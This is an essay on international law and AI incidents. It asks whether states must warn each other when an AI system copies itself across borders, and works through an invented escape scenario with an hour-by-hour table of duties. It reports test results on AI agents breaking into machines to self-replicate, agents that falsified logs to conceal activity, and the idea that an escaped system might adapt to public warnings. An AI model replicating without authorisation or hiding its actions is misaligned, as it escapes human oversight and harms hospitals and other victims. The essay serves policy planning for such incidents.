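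The new arrangements can also be read as evidence that governments do not believe they already have a duty to warn each other about AI incidents. If they did, they could have cited that duty when they called for cooperation. Setting up a channel or issuing a joint statement that creates only political expectations suggests that they wanted to remain free to decide whether to warn, as the nuclear powers did over weapons accidents in 1986.

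On the evidence so far, the second reading is more convincing about whether states have a custom of warning each other about uncontrolled AI as such. Too few governments have given such warnings, and it is hard to find one that said it had to. The incidents are much weaker evidence against the general duty to warn of serious danger. The Medicare breach did little measurable harm, OpenAI discovered it after it was over, and there is no sign that American officials knew. If they did not, their silence about a minor incident is almost no evidence of whether a government must warn others of a grave danger it knows about.

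That may change once more governments receive incident reports directly, as New York will from January 2027. If a developer reports that its agent is inside a foreign hospital's network and New York's officials tell nobody abroad, the hospital's government could later show when an American authority learned of it. That government would then have to decide whether to call the silence unacceptable or unlawful.

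## What would the duties require, hour by hour, if an AI system were spreading?

Nobody has shown that an AI system in the 2026 incidents copied itself to computers abroad. A system that did so would test the duties to warn and cooperate much more severely, because it could reach new countries while officials were still deciding whom to call. The invented case below sets out what each government would have to do, and when.

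### How close AI systems are to spreading on their own

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. *RepliBench*, an early paper on these tests, found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat. They managed many of the separate steps but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, with results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

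Later results are much stronger. In tests by the security laboratory Palisade Research, AI agents' best success rate at breaking into another computer and starting a working copy of themselves there rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, an agent left copies in four countries, taking about 50 minutes for each successful move. But the target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack.

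Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, completed the whole copying process on all eight machines, according to *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026). The machines were simulated devices that required no login, and the model directing the process ran on a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication.

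There is much less evidence from real conditions. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, said in May 2026 that he knew of no case outside a test, and he thought a company would probably notice such large files moving through its network (Futurism, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). Anthropic has not shown a system spreading through commercial data centres either (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). The case below therefore assumes an ability that nobody has demonstrated in the real world.

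### An invented case

A company in state A develops a powerful AI system. At hour 0 its engineers find ten unauthorised copies on rented servers abroad, six in state B and four in state C. The copies are stealing passwords and storing them in an account with a cloud company in A. The developer investigates for 20 hours before telling A's regulator.

State D detects the intrusion independently at hour 16, when a hospital there notices strange logins. D's national cyber response team traces them to a server in B and tells B at hour 17, without knowing that an AI system is responsible or that it came from A. At hour 18 the copies lock the hospital's computers, and ambulances start taking patients elsewhere.

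A 20-hour delay is fairly optimistic. OpenAI took at least 29 days after finding the Medicare breach to report it to Australia, and Anthropic did not identify one of its own January 2026 incidents until August.

### What the delay costs

If the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, a simple formula gives the total:

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

N0 is the number of copies at the start, N is the number after time t, and T is the time the number of copies takes to double. The number of doublings is t/T.

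Suppose there are 10 copies at first and the number doubles every six hours. After 24 hours there are 10 × 2⁴ = 160 copies, and after 72 hours there are 10 × 2¹² = 40,960. When A's regulator hears of the escape at hour 20, there are about 101. The number has grown tenfold while the developer investigated, and it would grow tenfold again during another 20 hours of silence.

The six-hour doubling time is only an assumption. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which implies a doubling time of under an hour, but it assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers called the result an upper limit. Zhou and Freeman expect small models on household devices to take days to double. According to the Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (volny.centrum.cz), a small model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on such devices. The table compares doubling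 times of six hours and three days.

| Time since discovery | Doubling every 6 hours | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 hours | 101 | 12 |
| 24 hours | 160 | 13 |
| 72 hours | 40,960 | 20 |
| 1 week | 2.7 billion | 50 |

The figure of 2.7 billion is absurd because the formula leaves out the supply of computers. Each copy needs a machine that is powerful enough to run it, reachable over the internet and badly protected. As these machines run out, the copies spend more time trying computers that they have already taken or cannot enter, so growth slows and eventually stops.

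Anthropic's figures suggest where that limit might be for a small model. Criminals built a network called Kimwolf out of more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anthropic estimates that a network about that size could hold roughly 133,000 copies. Ten copies would reach that number in about 82 hours if they doubled every six hours, or about 41 days if they doubled every three days. The system in the invented case is larger and needs proper servers, so its limit would probably be much lower.

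Growth can also stop earlier if owners and hosting firms delete copies faster than new ones appear. A warning can therefore work if it helps enough people remove copies, or keep them out of their systems, to make the total start falling, even if it doesn't lead anyone to every copy at once.

### What each state owes at each stage

In the table below, a duty is "well supported" if a court ruling or broad agreement among states supports it on similar facts. It is "arguable" if a lawyer could derive it from accepted rules but would have to win a disputed point. It is "without clear basis" if states would probably have to agree on a new rule to create it.

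| Hour | State | Duty | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | A | Have a rule that makes developers report an escape quickly | Arguable |
| 0–20 | A | Warn others of an escape that no official has heard about | Without clear basis |
| 16 | D | Tell B about the server | Arguable |
| 16 | D | Warn countries with no known link to the attack | Without clear basis |
| 17 | B | Act on D's report before the hospital suffers serious harm | Arguable |
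| 18 | B | Take reasonable steps to stop the attack on the hospital | Well supported |
| 20 | A | Warn D | Well supported |
| 20 | A | Stop the copies from using the account in A | Well supported |
| 20 | A | Warn B and C | Arguable |
| 20 | A | Issue a general warning to other states | Arguable |
| 21 | C | Act against the copies on its servers, once A has told it | Arguable |
| 24–72 | A, B, C and D | Exchange updates and consult on further measures | Arguable |
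| 24–72 | Countries with no copies and no victims | Send experts | Without clear basis |

During the first 20 hours, only the developer knows about the ten copies, and international law does not attribute the developer's knowledge to A. D can complain that A should have required a faster report, especially if A's law gave developers days or weeks to report. But the developer could telephone the hosting firms in B and C at hour 0 without waiting for its government, and if the ten copies were the only ones, a few calls might end the emergency.

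Under the prevention articles, D should still cooperate and share what it knows, even though it is a victim. By telling B about the server, D also puts B on notice. For the next hour, B could argue that a few strange logins are not serious enough to require action, but that argument fails once the hospital is turning patients away. Most governments that have taken a clear position would then expect B to act. The United States would too, because B has received notice. The United Kingdom and Israel might deny that the duty is binding.

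At hour 20, A learns of the escape and the threat to D, because the account in A contains the hospital's passwords. Lives are at risk and the copies are still using A's territory, so the facts are close enough to the Corfu Channel case to make the duty to warn D well supported. The hospital's computers are already locked, but D still needs the warning because the account may hold passwords for ten more hospitals.

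This conclusion depends a good deal on the account. If the copies kept their passwords in B, A could say that the danger no longer came from its territory. D would then have to rely on the no-harm rule, and the duty to warn would only be arguable.

B and C have suffered little harm, apart from the misuse of some rented servers. But A can't do much to protect D without telling B and C where the copies are. A lawyer could therefore argue that A owes it to D to warn B and C, even if it owes B and C nothing. C now learns of the copies for the first time and must consider what the copies might do to others. Its duty to act is weaker than B's because nobody has traced an attack to C's servers yet.

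If the warnings fail and the copies keep doubling, there will be thousands by the third day, probably in countries that nobody has warned. Each government that discovers copies attacking others from its territory takes on the same duties as B. A may no longer be the best informed. The states should keep sharing what they know and consult on further measures, but none has to wait for the others before disconnecting a copy on its own territory.

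### Whom to warn when any country could be next

Article 17 of the prevention articles requires State A to warn the states "likely" to be affected. An AI system that can enter any badly protected server might reach almost any country, so State A has to use the evidence it has to rank countries by how likely they are to be affected.

1. It should telephone the countries whose organisations appear in the list of stolen passwords, starting with those where lives are at risk.
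2. It should call the countries where the known copies are running, because only they can compel the hosting firms to act.
3. It should write to countries that make heavy use of any software the copies are exploiting.
4. It should send a general warning to everyone else.

A should make the first call before finishing the whole list. In the fast case, the number of copies would double while A spent six hours identifying every possible victim.

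A public announcement could probably serve as the general warning, like a notice to shipping about a minefield. But D also needs a direct warning, as the British ships did in the Corfu Channel. A hospital's night staff are unlikely to see a public announcement, and one that leaves out the stolen passwords would not tell them what to change.

A public warning could reach people whom diplomatic messages would miss, such as the owners of household devices running copies of the system. Many of them would never know they had a copy unless they heard about it on the news. But a system connected to the internet might also read the announcement and change its methods. That worry is reasonable, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by the American broadcaster VOA. A could publish simple protective advice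 and send the technical details privately.

### Which channels a government could use

A's quickest option is probably to have its national cyber response team call its counterparts in the other countries, whose engineers would know what to do with a list of stolen passwords. At a UN meeting in 2026, Tonga credited relationships of this kind with bringing it rapid help after an attack on its health system, according to the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. But a response team may lack the authority to order a company to disconnect a server, so A should also call each country's foreign ministry or national emergency office.

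If A does not know whom to call, it can look in the UN's Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, which lists technical and diplomatic contacts. States agreed to create the directory in 2022, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024, by which time 92 states had named a contact (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) describes the directory's purpose as secure, direct communication about computer incidents, including those that affect critical infrastructure. A could therefore use it to report that a hospital has been locked out of its computers.

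The directory is voluntary, so a state that receives a message through it has no duty under the scheme to answer. It is also rather slow for this purpose. To test it, the UN emails the contacts and asks them to reply within 24 hours. A contact could pass that test even if ten copies of the AI system became 160 before it replied. The UN held a first simulation exercise in March 2025 and shared an example message template the same month, but some states were uneasy about adding a platform for sharing information in real time.

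At the 2026 meeting, Argentina argued that the directory's success would depend on regular tests and on states trusting it enough to use it in an incident. Vanuatu said that the same few officials may have to run the UN directory, the contact network under the UN's cybercrime convention, the links between response teams and various regional arrangements. It asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. Governments could agree that, when an AI system is spreading, response teams receive the technical details, while diplomatic contacts receive the same message and make sure somebody acts on it.

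Some pairs of states may have their own channel. If A and D were the United States and China, they could use the AI incident channel they announced in September 2026, once it is working. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on incidents causing serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely reason to use it.

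A should send the message through several channels at once, with the same reference number on each copy, so that two offices in D do not treat it as two incidents. It should also ask for confirmation that a person has read the message, because an unanswered email to a listed contact is better evidence of good faith than no warning but does not help the hospital.

### What the warnings should contain

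The nuclear convention's two-stage notice, in which a state sends a few facts immediately and the details later, is a good model. A's first message in the invented case might read as follows.

> The government of A is sending this warning to the cyber response teams and foreign ministries of B, C and D. An AI system run by a company in A is copying itself to servers in other countries without the company's permission. We have confirmed that the company found ten copies 20 hours ago, six in B and four in C, and that they are stealing passwords, including passwords for a hospital in D. We suspect that there are now more copies in places we have not identified. D should change the passwords on the attached list immediately. B and C should disconnect the listed servers from the internet but leave them switched on, so that investigators can examine them. Our duty officer will answer the number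 below at any hour. We will send an update within two hours, even if we have learned nothing new.

Like the first nuclear notice, this message gives the nature, time and place of the emergency. It also includes urgent advice, because changing a password takes minutes and may prevent the harm altogether. The nuclear treaty leaves such advice to the second message. A can send each country only the passwords or server addresses that concern it.

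The updates should cover:

- how many copies the states have found, when and in which countries
- how the copies enter other machines, and which software or accounts are at risk
- what harm the system could do, including harm it has not done so far
- the suspected or established cause of the escape
- which countermeasures have worked and which have failed
- any corrections to earlier messages.

The counts of copies take the place of the nuclear treaty's weather data. If investigators establish that there were 10 copies at hour 0 and 40 at hour 12, the number has doubled twice, so the doubling time is about six hours. A can then estimate how much time the other states have. It should treat the estimate with caution, because the number of copies found can also rise when more people start looking. B, C and D need to report their own counts, since A's developer can't see what is running on foreign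 servers.

The last update should explain why A thinks the emergency is over. This is harder to show than it is for a damaged reactor, because one overlooked copy would become 4,096 in three days if the number of copies doubled every six hours. A should wait to send this update until searches in all the countries involved have found nothing for several doubling times.

### If the copies did no visible damage

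Now suppose the copies never lock the hospital's computers. They still spread at the same rate and steal the same passwords, and D still traces the strange logins to B.

A's duty to warn D falls from well supported to arguable. No patient is in immediate danger, so D would have to show that the stolen passwords alone created an imminent threat. That would be easier if the developer's tests had shown that the system could disable a hospital, and harder if the system had only collected passwords. B's duty to stop the server also becomes arguable, because several governments accept a duty to act only when the consequences are serious.

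A's duty to warn B and C is still arguable but weaker, since it depended largely on protecting patients in D. B and C would have to show that the unauthorised copies violated their own rights or were likely to cause significant harm. A general warning to every other state would have no clear basis. The channel between the United States and China might not apply, because idle copies would meet Triolo's suggested trigger but not Chan's.

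A would still be wise to call all three countries at hour 20. It would risk little more than embarrassment, and the copies might not have used the passwords yet. Suppose they lock the hospital's computers at hour 60. A's duty to warn D would then be well supported, but there would be 10,240 copies, up from 101 at hour 20.
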